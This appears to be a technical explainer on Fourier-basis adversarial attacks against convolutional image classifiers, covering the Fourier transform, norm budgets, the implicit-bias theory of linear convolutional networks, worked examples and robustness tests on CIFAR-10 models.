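# Fourier-basis adversarial attacks on convolutional networks

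## Images as sums of waves, and attacks measured by norms

Fourier-basis adversarial attacks are small changes to an image, built or limited in terms of waves rather than pixels, that make an image classifier change its answer. Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. Waves suit these networks because this sliding operation only strengthens or weakens each wave and shifts it, and never turns one wave into another. The experiments mostly use MNIST (gray handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (color pictures in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

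### The Fourier transform of an image

If every pixel in an 8-by-8 grayscale image has the same brightness, one number describes the whole image. If the brightness instead rises and falls once from the left edge to the right, the image is a low-frequency wave. A checkerboard, where the brightness flips at every pixel, is the highest-frequency wave that fits on the grid. Stripes of various widths and tilts fall in between. Every image is a sum of such waves. Broad smooth areas come mostly from the low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine texture require the high ones.

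The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image holds. For an image x with N rows and N columns it is

X[u,v] = (1/N) Σ x[m,n] · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

where the sum runs over all rows m and columns n, i is the square root of −1, and u and v count the cycles that the wave completes down and across the image. Each X[u,v] is a Fourier coefficient, a complex number. Its magnitude gives the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle gives the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. Phase matters more than one might guess: according to *Advanced Image Representation*, an image stripped of it can become impossible to recognize.

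Pixel values are real but the waves are complex, so the coefficients of an image come in pairs. The coefficient at (N−u, N−v) is the complex conjugate of the one at (u,v), with the same amplitude and the opposite phase. A striped picture in MIT's lecture slides *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) can therefore be labeled either (3,−4) or (−3,4). Similarly, frequency 7 on an 8-pixel row is slow because it is the partner of frequency 1, and the fastest wave is halfway, at frequency 4. A few coefficients are their own partners. For a single row of even length, *Linear Space-Invariant (LSI) Systems* (2025) lists these as the mean and the fastest wave. Adding any other real wave means changing two coefficients, so the attack in Tsuzuku and Sato's *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which adds a single wave to an image, changes both.

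*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) puts low frequencies at the center of its plots, while Tsuzuku and Sato put high frequencies there, so readers of the original papers should check which layout a plot uses.

The factor 1/N in the formula makes the transform unitary. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe a unitary transform as a change of coordinates that involves only rotations and reflections. Since those leave lengths alone, Parseval's identity follows:

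Σ |x[m,n]|² = Σ |X[u,v]|²

Under the unitary Fourier transform, which is assumed for all sizes below, the squared pixel values and the squared amplitudes have the same total. Other scalings are common (the MIT slides divide by the number of pixels, N²), and under them the two totals differ by a constant factor. A perturbation size measured on Fourier coefficients therefore means little unless the scaling is known.

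### Perturbations and budgets

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x) while the size of δ stays within a budget ε. The usual measures of size are the ℓp norms, which Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, also use:

‖δ‖p = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

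With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change in one pixel or spread it over many. With p = 2, it is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows and equals the largest single change, so under an ℓ∞ bound of ε the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. A common ℓ∞ bound on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

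The attacker normally has to search for δ separately for each image. They compute the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's output is) with respect to the pixels, then change the pixel values to increase the loss. Against a linear model, one step is enough, and under an ℓ∞ budget the worst perturbation changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

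A universal perturbation is one fixed vector, within a norm budget, that changes the label of most natural images, so an attacker doesn't have to search for a new perturbation for each image. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues presented an algorithm for finding such vectors in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. The algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current vector leaves an image's label unchanged, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that moves that image across the classifier's decision boundary, then brings the total back within the budget. They computed vectors from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255. On 50,000 other images, these vectors changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks was the target. The vector computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half the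 labels on each of the other five networks.

That percentage is the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. It differs from an error rate because it also counts images whose label changes from wrong to right.

Applying any of these norms to the Fourier coefficients of δ gives a Fourier-ℓp norm. By Parseval's identity, the Fourier-ℓ2 norm equals the pixel ℓ2 norm. The other Fourier norms can differ from their pixel counterparts, as two perturbations of a single 32-by-32 channel show, each with ℓ2 length 1. The first changes a single pixel by 1, and the second is a real wave with three cycles in one direction and four in the other.

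| Norm | Single pixel | Single wave |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ1 | 1 | 28.7 |
| Pixel ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.044 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | 32 | 1.41 |
| Fourier-ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.71 |

The single-pixel change spreads evenly over all 1,024 frequencies. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that perturbations sparse in space can be dense in the Fourier domain. The wave has two nonzero Fourier coefficients but changes nearly every pixel.

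So a budget of 8/255 allows different perturbations in the two domains. If it caps every Fourier coefficient, an attacker can align all the phases to concentrate the perturbation on one pixel and turn it from black to white, since 32 × 8 is 256 brightness levels. A cap on every pixel rules this out but allows a wave whose two Fourier coefficients are each sixteen times the Fourier cap. Neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one attack need not carry over to the other.

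Two attacks built on this contrast recur throughout the literature. Faghri and colleagues' Fourier-ℓ∞ attack can change every frequency, each by at most ε. Tsuzuku and Sato's single Fourier attack puts its entire budget into one wave and adds that wave to every image, so the perturbation is universal by construction.

### Why convolution acts on each frequency separately

A convolution slides a list of weights, the filter, along a signal and outputs a weighted sum at each position. It is circular if the signal wraps round, so that the last pixel is a neighbor of the first. The simplest useful filter has three weights of 1/3 and replaces each pixel by the average of itself and its two neighbors. MIT's *Blur Filters*, a textbook chapter, works through the unscaled version, with weights of 1. Divided by three, its examples come out as follows:

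- The constant signal 1, 1, 1, … stays as it was, so its factor is 1.
- The wave ½, ½, −1, ½, ½, −1, … becomes zero everywhere.
- The fastest wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, …, becomes −⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅓, …, so its factor is −⅓. It survives at a third of its strength, with crests and troughs swapped.

No output contains a wave that was missing from the input. Trigonometry gives the reason. If pixel n has the value cos(θn), its two neighbors add up to 2 cos(θ) · cos(θn), and the average of all three is

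[(1 + 2 cos θ)/3] · cos(θn)

The bracket depends only on θ, the angle by which the wave advances per pixel, which is 2πk/N for frequency k. On a row of 12 pixels, the factors for frequencies 0 to 6 are 1, 0.91, 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.24 and −0.33. Averaging removes fine detail rather poorly because the strength falls to zero and then rises again. Weights of ¼, ½, ¼ do better because their factor, (1 + cos θ)/2, falls steadily from 1 to 0.

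The same is true of any convolution, not just averaging. A convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input, and shifting a complex wave multiplies it by a constant, so the filter multiplies each wave by a single complex number. That number is the filter's Fourier coefficient at that frequency, up to a constant that depends on the scaling. (Faghri and colleagues absorb the constant by dividing the convolution by √d, for a signal of d samples.) This result, the convolution theorem, also holds in two dimensions, with (u,v) in place of k.

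If two filters follow one another with nothing in between, their factors multiply. Applying the averaging filter twice leaves frequency 1 at 0.83 of its original strength and frequency 3 at 0.11. The range of possible factors depends on filter size. A full-width filter, as large as the image, can multiply each conjugate pair of frequencies by any factor, including zero for all pairs but one. A small-kernel filter with only three weights produces smooth curves like the one above. The theory deals with full-width filters, but networks in practice use small ones. They also usually pad the image border with zeros instead of wrapping it round, which makes the frequency-by-frequency rule approximate near the edges.

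### Architectures and training

A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs, with a separate weight for each input-output pair. Its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbors. A convolutional layer applies the same filters, usually many, at every position. Its stride is the number of pixels the filters move between outputs, so a stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction. Pooling also shrinks the grid, by replacing each small block of values with its average or maximum. Striding and pooling can both merge different frequencies into one, which is called aliasing.

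A network normally applies a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Without such functions the network is linear, and for a two-class problem its layers multiply out to a single end-to-end weight vector with one weight per pixel.

A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly mixes the vectors in proportions it computes from the vectors themselves.

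Architecture matters partly because it affects which weights training finds. Large networks have more weights than the training images can determine, so infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 1. Any weights that add up to 1 fit. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from (0, 0), it always changes both weights equally and ends at (½, ½). A procedure that starts at the same point but adjusts only the first weight until the error vanishes ends at (1, 0). Both solutions fit the training example, but an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.4 can change the first model's output by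 up to 0.2 and the second's by up to 0.4.

The optimizer is only one source of such a preference. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) also list the architecture and the initial weights in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. So a fully connected network and a convolutional network may learn different linear functions from the same images, even when both can represent exactly the same set of linear functions.

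Robustness can also come from adversarial training, which searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Repeating this search takes more computation than ordinary training, and the more robust network is usually less accurate on unperturbed images.

Gradient descent on linear convolutional networks with full-width filters favors end-to-end weights made of few frequencies, an implicit bias that theory describes exactly. Such a network should withstand attacks in which every Fourier coefficient must stay under a cap, but should be comparatively weak against attacks that can put the whole budget into a single well-chosen wave. Working image classifiers may not show these strengths and weaknesses, because they have nonlinear layers, small filters and pooling, and they learn from photographs, whose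 frequencies are very unevenly distributed.

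## What the theory of linear convolutional networks predicts

A linear network for two classes labels a signal x by the sign of ⟨β, x⟩, the sum of the products β[n]·x[n], where β is the end-to-end weight vector. With labels y of +1 and −1, the product y⟨β, x⟩ is positive when the network classifies x correctly. Its smallest value over the training examples is the margin. If some β gives a positive margin, the data are linearly separable, and infinitely many other weight vectors separate them too. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the one gradient descent finds depends on whether the layers are convolutional or fully connected.

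### The theorem and its conditions

The convolutional network in the theorem has L − 1 circular convolutional layers, each with one full-width filter, followed by a fully connected layer with a single output. Like a fully connected linear network, it can represent every linear classifier. Training uses gradient descent on the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−y⟨β, x⟩) over the examples. On separable data this loss approaches zero only as β grows without limit, so the theorem describes the direction in which β grows.

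For fully connected networks of any depth, that direction solves

minimize ‖β‖2 subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example

which is also the problem that a hard-margin support vector machine solves. For convolutional networks the constraints are the same but the norm is different:

minimize ‖β̂‖p with p = 2/L

Here β̂ is the vector of Fourier coefficients of β. The value of p is 1 for two layers, which gives the Fourier-ℓ1 norm, 2/3 for three layers and 1/2 for four. Smaller values of p favor sparser solutions, with fewer nonzero coefficients. Gradient descent finds the global minimum with two layers, but with more layers the theorem guarantees only a first-order stationary point, where no small step allowed by the constraints lowers the norm to first order.

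The result holds for almost all separable datasets and almost all initial weights, given small enough steps. It also assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights settle into a direction that separates the classes, and that the gradients and the phases of β̂ settle. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) later proved the 2/L result with fewer of these assumptions, using gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

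Some of the simplifications seem to matter little. Gunasekar and colleagues treat one-dimensional signals, but the argument carries over directly to images. Using one filter per layer isn't much of a restriction either, at least with two layers. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, proved that for grayscale inputs extra filters leave the favored norm unchanged. With color inputs and full-width filters, the favored norm takes the root of the summed squares of the three color channels at each frequency, then adds these values over all frequencies. The solution should still use few frequencies, but it will tend to use each in all three colors.

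Other simplifications matter more. The favored norm depends on filter width. It is plain ℓ2 for one-pixel filters, and for the small filters of practical networks it lies between ℓ2 and the norm for full-width filters. The loss function also matters. For regression with squared error, Yun and colleagues found that the favored quantity moves from an ℓ1-like norm toward an ℓ2-like one as the initial weights get larger. The number of classes may matter too, because the theorem covers a single output and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, even a two-layer fully connected network with several outputs favors weight matrices with a small sum of singular values rather than the plain ℓ2 solution, so the fully connected side of the comparison is less simple in practice than in the theorem.

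### Why depth favors few frequencies

By the convolution theorem, each coefficient β̂[k] is a product of L factors, one from each layer. Gradient descent on the exponential loss, meanwhile, leads toward weights whose squares have a small total for the margin they achieve. (This holds for a broad class of linear networks, again up to stationary points.) The cheapest way to make a product of size c from L factors is to give every factor the size c^(1/L), which costs L·c^(2/L) in squared weights. Over all frequencies the bill is

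L · Σ |β̂[k]|^(2/L)

and this is small exactly when the ℓp norm of β̂ with p = 2/L is small.

Depth changes how the penalty on one coefficient of size 1 compares with the total penalty on four coefficients of size ¼. In a one-layer model, the penalty is 1 for the single coefficient and 0.25 for the four, so spreading weight over many frequencies lowers it. With two layers, the penalty is 2 in both cases, so spreading has no advantage and weight goes wherever it adds the most margin. With three layers, the penalty is 3 for the single coefficient and 4.8 for the four, and with four layers it is 4 and 8.

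The first layer of a fully connected network can compute the whole weighted sum in one hidden unit, and the later layers only have to scale the result, so the network doesn't need a separate chain of factors for each frequency. The smallest sum of squared weights that can produce β is L·‖β‖2^(2/L), which at a given depth L depends only on the length of β. Depth changes this value, but the shortest β that meets the constraints still minimizes it.

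### From few frequencies to robustness

Suppose an attacker adds δ to an example. The output changes by ⟨β, δ⟩. A unitary transform preserves such products as well as lengths, so this change equals the sum of β̂[k] times the complex conjugate of δ̂[k]. If no coefficient of δ exceeds ε in amplitude, no term exceeds ε|β̂[k]|, and therefore

margin lost ≤ ε · Σ |β̂[k]| = ε‖β̂‖1

The attacker can reach this bound by giving every wave the full amplitude ε and choosing each phase to oppose β̂. So the network gets every training example right as long as ε stays below

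margin / ‖β̂‖1

This ratio is the maximally robust ε for the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack. Scaling β multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so we can set the margin to 1 without changing the ratio. The most robust linear classifier is then the one with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Under the conditions of the theorem, gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network converges to this classifier, so Faghri and colleagues conclude in a corollary that the network becomes maximally robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks without adversarial training.

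The general principle comes from earlier work on robust optimization. Every norm used to limit an attacker's perturbation has a dual norm, which, applied to a linear classifier's weights, gives the largest change in output that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For a given margin, the most robust linear classifier is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm. The dual of Fourier-ℓ∞ is Fourier-ℓ1. Because ℓ2 is its own dual, the fully connected network is maximally robust to ℓ2 attacks. For the color networks above, the same reasoning gives an attack that caps the combined amplitude of the three channels at each frequency.

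The guarantee covers only perturbed training examples, not new images. The robust ε may also be small, though no other linear classifier has a larger one on the same data. But *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* points out that any perturbation that succeeds must exceed the robust ε in at least one frequency. A one-pixel attack on a 32-by-32 grayscale image spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it must be more than 32 times as large as the robust ε.

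Now swap the roles of the sum and the maximum. Under a Fourier-ℓ1 budget the amplitudes of δ may add up to at most ε, and the same calculation gives

margin lost ≤ ε · max |β̂[k]|

The attacker reaches this bound by putting the whole budget on the frequency where β̂ is largest, split between the two conjugate partners if the frequency has a partner. The worst attack is therefore a single wave. It doesn't depend on the image x, because a perturbation δ changes a linear model's output by ⟨β, δ⟩ whatever x is. The wave lowers every image's score by the same amount, which pushes only one of the two classes toward the boundary. To push the other class toward the boundary, the attacker flips the wave's sign.

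The best defense against such an attack is to spread β̂ evenly so that its largest coefficient stays small, but the convolutional bias works against this, to an extent that depends on the data. With a single training example, the convolutional solution is never more robust than the fully connected one under a Fourier-ℓ1 budget. With many examples, the theorem doesn't guarantee this ordering, because a small sum of amplitudes doesn't determine the largest one. The convolutional solution's comparative weakness against single waves is therefore an expectation, whereas its maximal robustness to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks is proved.

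### An example with two pixels

Take one training signal, x = (3, 1)/√2, with label +1. Its Fourier coefficients are (2, 1): 2 for the mean and 1 for the fastest wave, which on two pixels is the only other frequency. Both are real, so the constraint is simply

2β̂[0] + β̂[1] ≥ 1

Among the β̂ with a margin of 1, (½, 0) has the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, which is ½. It puts all the weight on the mean, where each unit of weight produces twice as much output. The smallest ℓ2 norm is at β̂ = (0.4, 0.2), which points in the same direction as the signal. The two-layer convolutional network converges in direction to (½, 0) and the fully connected network to (0.4, 0.2). Because both have a margin of 1, the robust ε is 1 divided by the relevant norm.

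| Attack budget | Margin lost at size ε | Robust ε, convolutional | Robust ε, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | ε × sum of amplitudes of β̂ | 2 | 1.67 |
| ℓ2 | ε × length of β̂ | 2 | 2.24 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | ε × largest amplitude of β̂ | 2 | 2.5 |

A Fourier-ℓ∞ attack of size 1.67 changes the coefficients from (2, 1) to (0.33, −0.67), which reduces the fully connected network's output to 0.4 × 0.33 − 0.2 × 0.67 = 0. The convolutional network has no weight on the second coefficient, so the attacker must remove the first one entirely, which takes ε = 2. A Fourier-ℓ1 attack of size 2 can also remove the first coefficient. This reduces the convolutional output to zero, but the second coefficient keeps the fully connected output at 0.2. Neither network is as robust to Fourier-ℓ1 attacks as possible. Weights of (⅓, ⅓) would withstand a Fourier-ℓ1 attack of size 3, but their Fourier-ℓ∞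 robustness would be only 1.5.

These differences are modest because there are only two frequencies. They are larger for a signal of 1,025 samples with a coefficient of 32 at the mean and amplitude 1 at each of the other 1,024 frequencies. The convolutional solution again uses only the mean and withstands a Fourier-ℓ∞ attack of size 32. The fully connected solution withstands only 1.9, because it puts a small weight on each of the other 1,024 frequencies and the effects of perturbing them all add up. Against a Fourier-ℓ1 attack, the convolutional solution withstands 32 and the fully connected solution 64.

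In the two-pixel example, the favored frequency happens to be the lowest one. If the second pixel changes sign, so that x = (3, −1)/√2, the coefficients become (1, 2). The convolutional solution is then (0, ½), which relies entirely on the fastest wave, and every number in the table stays the same. Nothing in the norms refers to the order of the frequencies, and Faghri and colleagues themselves note that their corollary doesn't distinguish low from high ones. **The theory predicts reliance on few frequencies, and leaves it to the training data whether these are high or low.**

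### How slowly the limit can arrive

The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, and the two-pixel example shows how much finite training can differ from it. If every factor in the two-layer convolutional network starts at 0.1, both coefficients of β start at 0.01. Under gradient flow, each coefficient grows in proportion to its own size and to the matching coefficient of the signal. Therefore β̂[1] = √(0.01 · β̂[0]), so the weaker frequency falls behind but keeps growing.

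When the coefficients reach 1 and 0.1, the loss is 0.12 and the robust ε for the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack is 1.91. At 4 and 0.2, the loss is 0.0003 and the robust ε rises to 1.95. The weaker coefficient doesn't fall to 1% of the stronger one until they reach 100 and 1, when the loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷. Larger initial weights lower the robust ε. If every factor starts at 1, it is only 1.64 when the loss reaches 0.0003, slightly below the fully connected solution's 1.67.

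On synthetic data, trained two-layer linear convolutional networks also ended up somewhat less robust than the optimum that a convex solver found. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* attributes this gap to finite training time and finds that its size depends on the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights. Tuning the initial scale closed the gap for signals with two samples, but finding a good scale was harder with 100. A network trained for an ordinary length of time may therefore show only part of the bias, even when every other condition of the theorem holds.

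### Why the corollary stops at two layers

The corollary doesn't extend to deeper networks, although their preference for sparser solutions might suggest that they are even more robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks. There are two reasons for this.

Gradient descent may stop at a poor stationary point. Training a three-layer network on the two-pixel signal favors a small value of |β̂[0]|^(2/3) + |β̂[1]|^(2/3). The best solution is still (½, 0), with a value of 0.63, but (0, 1) is also a stationary point, with a value of 1. Moving a little weight to the better frequency, say to (0.01, 0.98), raises the value to 1.03, so a small step doesn't help. A network that ends up at (0, 1) has a robust ε of 1, half of what two layers achieve and well below the fully connected figure. With two layers, (0, 1) is not a stationary point, because the same move lowers the Fourier-ℓ1 norm from 1 to 0.99.

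The other reason is that the sparsest solution need not have the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Take two training signals, both labeled +1, with coefficients (2, 0, 0.9) and (0, 2, 0.9) on three waves (one real number per wave, for simplicity). The weights (½, ½, 0) give a margin of 1, as do the weights (0, 0, 1.11), which use only the wave that the signals share. The first weights are more robust to the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack because their Fourier-ℓ1 norm is 1, compared with 1.11 for the second. A three-layer network at its true optimum has the second weights, because the quantity it minimizes is smaller for that one nonzero coefficient than for the other two. This lowers the robust ε only slightly under a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget, from 1 to 0.9, but under a Fourier-ℓ1 budget it falls from 2 to 0.9.

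A dual norm always satisfies the triangle inequality, but the ℓp expression violates it when p is below 1. The deep network's favored quantity therefore isn't the dual of any norm, so the argument can't identify a norm-bounded attack to which that network would be maximally robust. Extra depth should concentrate β̂ further and, if anything, make the network more vulnerable to single waves. The theory doesn't establish how extra depth affects Fourier-ℓ∞ robustness.

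### Predictions for real networks

In a nonlinear network, the closest counterpart to β is the input gradient, the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, which differs from image to image. Faghri and colleagues show that the duality argument still works for a classifier that is linear within distance ε of each training image, with the gradient in place of β. The argument fails if the gradient changes within that distance. For example, a network with almost no gradient at an image but a steep one nearby can look more robust than it is.

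The theorem doesn't establish whether training also pushes these gradients toward few frequencies. Gunasekar and colleagues expected networks with pooling, nonlinear layers and many parallel filters to have a related bias, though not exactly the same one. If they are right, the predictions below should hold for networks trained on the same images to similar accuracy. A failed prediction would count against extending the theory to practical networks, but would not disprove the theorem.

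| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Input gradients of convolutional networks concentrate on fewer frequencies than those of fully connected networks. | Gradients of both kinds of network spread over equally many frequencies. |
| Convolutional networks withstand larger Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks than fully connected ones. | Fully connected networks withstand attacks at least as large. |
| Under a Fourier-ℓ1 budget, the worst attack is close to a single wave, and it harms convolutional networks more. | Mixtures of many waves do clearly better, or fully connected networks suffer as much. |
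| Adding convolutional layers concentrates the gradient further. | Concentration stays the same or falls with depth. |
| Shrinking the filters weakens the concentration. | Networks with small filters rely on as few frequencies as those with full-width filters, or fewer. |
| The fragile frequencies change when the training data favors different ones. | The same band stays fragile whatever the data, which would point to a cause outside this theory. |

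## Attacks that cap every Fourier coefficient

*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* explains that the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack came from theory, whereas researchers usually design attacks to defeat existing models. According to the theory, two-layer linear convolutional networks should resist this attack as well as any linear classifier can. A working attack let Faghri and colleagues check the theory on such networks and then try the same budget on deep ones.

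### The attack step by step

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, and take its Fourier transform ĝ.
2. Set every coefficient to amplitude ε but keep its phase: δ̂[k] = ε · ĝ[k] / |ĝ[k]|.
3. Transform δ̂ back to pixels and add the result to the image.
4. Repeat from the new image, each time bringing the total perturbation back within the budget.

The second step is the complex version of the sign step in ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. It divides each complex number by its amplitude, leaving only the phase, just as dividing a real number by its absolute value leaves only +1 or −1. One pass is enough against a linear model, but a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to repeat the steps.

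A row of four pixels with gradient (1, 4, 1, 0) has Fourier coefficients 3, −2i, −1 and 2i. Setting each amplitude to ε gives ε, −iε, −ε and iε, and transforming back gives (0, 2ε, 0, 0). The gradient is a smooth bump, but the perturbation changes only the pixel at its peak. It changes a linear output by 4 × 2ε = 8ε, whereas the ordinary sign step changes three pixels by ε each and the output by 6ε.

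The imaginary parts always cancel, as they do in this example. The gradient is real, so its coefficients come in conjugate pairs. The second step gives both coefficients in a pair the amplitude ε and keeps their phases opposite, as a real image requires. A coefficient without a separate partner is real and becomes +ε or −ε. In practice, rounding errors leave tiny imaginary parts, which Faghri and colleagues discard.

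Projecting the perturbation back into the budget is simple because the cap applies to each coefficient separately. The projection reduces any amplitude above ε to ε, keeps the phase, and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. But pixel values must also stay between black and white, and clipping them to that range can push some coefficients back over the cap.

### What the cap permits

On a 32-by-32 channel, an attacker who makes all 1,024 waves peak at one pixel changes it by

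1,024 · ε / 32 = 32ε

which at ε = 8/255 is enough to turn it from black to white. The waves cancel everywhere else. A single real wave, by contrast, can change the brightness by at most 2ε/32, or half a brightness level, which is less than the rounding step of an ordinary image file. The attack gets its strength from adding up many waves that would be invisible on their own.

The table compares budgets on a CIFAR-10 image, before any clipping. Its first three numeric columns are in brightness levels out of 255, and the last is the ℓ2 length over all three color channels, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

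| Budget | Strongest single wave | Largest change to one pixel | Root-mean-square change at full budget | ℓ2 length at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 256 | 8 | 1.74 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞, 20/255 | 1.25 | 640 | 20 | 4.35 |

At the same ε, the pixel cap and the Fourier cap allow the same maximum total length, but the pixel cap limits the change to each pixel, while the Fourier cap limits the change to each frequency. This is consistent with plots of CIFAR-10 perturbations by Faghri and colleagues, in which pixel ℓ∞ perturbations looked like random noise and Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations were concentrated on fine details of the pictured object. The four-pixel example suggests that this happens because the Fourier attack raises all frequencies to the same amplitude, which strengthens the weak ones. If those are the high frequencies,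 a smooth gradient produces a sharp perturbation.

The effect of a given ε depends on the image size. On a 224-by-224 channel, a common size for ImageNet, a cap of 8/255 would in principle let one pixel change by 1,792 levels, seven times the full range. At that size, a cap of about 1.1/255 is enough to turn a black pixel white.

### Separate caps for high and low frequencies

The attacker can vary the cap by frequency by replacing ε with a grid of caps, one per frequency, and multiplying it into the second step. Setting the caps to zero outside a chosen band confines the perturbation to that band, as long as both frequencies in each pair get the same cap. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* also suggests choosing the caps so that the perturbations resemble natural corruptions such as blur.

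Perturbations restricted to high frequencies stayed on fine details of the image. Those restricted to low frequencies spread over the whole image and needed a much higher cap. Against a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the low-frequency attack failed at 8/255, the cap used for the other attacks in the comparison, so Faghri and colleagues raised the cap for that attack to 50/255. In another set of pictures, they used 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones.

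These ratios probably overstate the difference. A cap on each coefficient allows a total length of ε times the square root of the number of coefficients, and a low-frequency band usually contains few. If the band includes every wave with at most four cycles in each direction, it contains 81 of the 1,024 coefficients, and a cap of 50/255 allows a length of 1.76 per channel. The unrestricted attack at 8/255 has a length of 1.00, so a cap six times larger makes the perturbation less than twice as long. This network may still be easier to attack at high frequencies, but a fair test would give both bands the same perturbation length or the same number of coefficients. Other researchers have studied low-frequency attacks under pixel budgets, and their results depend on the defense.

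### The test on synthetic data

The corollary concerns linear networks, and Faghri and colleagues tested it on random data. They drew training examples with 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates and labeled them with a random linear classifier, so the two classes were always separable. They set the ratio of dimensions to examples, d/n, to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 examples down to about three. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

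For each dataset, they compared three ways of finding a classifier. The first used a convex solver to find the classifier with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm, which gives the best possible robustness to the attack. The second used explicit regularization, adding a small multiple of this norm to the loss. The third ran ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network for 10,000 steps. To measure the maximally robust ε, they tested the training examples with attacks of various sizes and took the largest size at which the classifier still made no mistakes. They also calculated ε exactly from the margin, and the results matched.

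Explicit regularization gave about the same robustness as the solver's solution. The convolutional network converged slowly and remained somewhat less robust, probably because its training time was finite. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* reports that the Fourier transform was scaled correctly, higher numerical precision made no difference, and the convolution code passed its tests, so a programming error is unlikely. The thesis also says that the original theorem may be missing a condition.

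Companion experiments with pixel norms confirmed the same principle for other optimizers. Gradient descent on a plain linear model led to maximal ℓ2 robustness, coordinate descent (which changes one weight at a time) to maximal ℓ∞ robustness, and sign gradient descent (which moves every weight by the same amount) to maximal ℓ1 robustness. The methods differed more as the number of dimensions per example (d/n) grew, because more classifiers then fit the data and the optimizer affects which one training finds.

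Random data suit this purpose because no frequency is more useful than another on average, so any preference for a few frequencies comes from training. In photographs, some frequencies are more useful than others, and the networks that classify photographs also differ from those trained on random data.

### The test on CIFAR-10 networks

For deep networks, Faghri and colleagues used 25 trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Ten were adversarially trained against pixel ℓ∞ attacks and eight against ℓ2 attacks. Six were trained to resist corruptions such as noise and blur, and one had only standard training.

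They built the Fourier budget into two attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used collection, and ran each for 20 iterations without restarts. They tried values of ε up to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255. A model's maximally robust ε was the largest value at which the attacks lowered its test accuracy by at most one percentage point.

This differs from the theoretical quantity of the same name, which requires every training image to keep its correct label. Counting test images is sensible for deep networks, but the one-point rule depends on the few test images closest to a decision boundary, so two models with the same score can behave very differently on the other images. The rule also compares each model only with itself, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would never lose a point and would get the highest score. Because an attack can miss perturbations that exist, the measured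 ε is an upper estimate of the true one.

Faghri and colleagues found that models trained for corruption robustness had a maximally robust ε similar to that of adversarially trained models. At ε = 20/255, which they call perceptually small, every model's accuracy was close to zero. They conclude that Fourier-ℓ∞ is a strong attack against current robust models.

The first result is surprising because adversarial training takes much more computation and directly targets worst-case perturbations. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two kinds of training. Two of the six corruption-trained models used a relaxed form of adversarial training, in which a perceptual similarity measure limits the perturbations. The other four used random noise or mixtures of image distortions, so adversarial training can't account for their scores.

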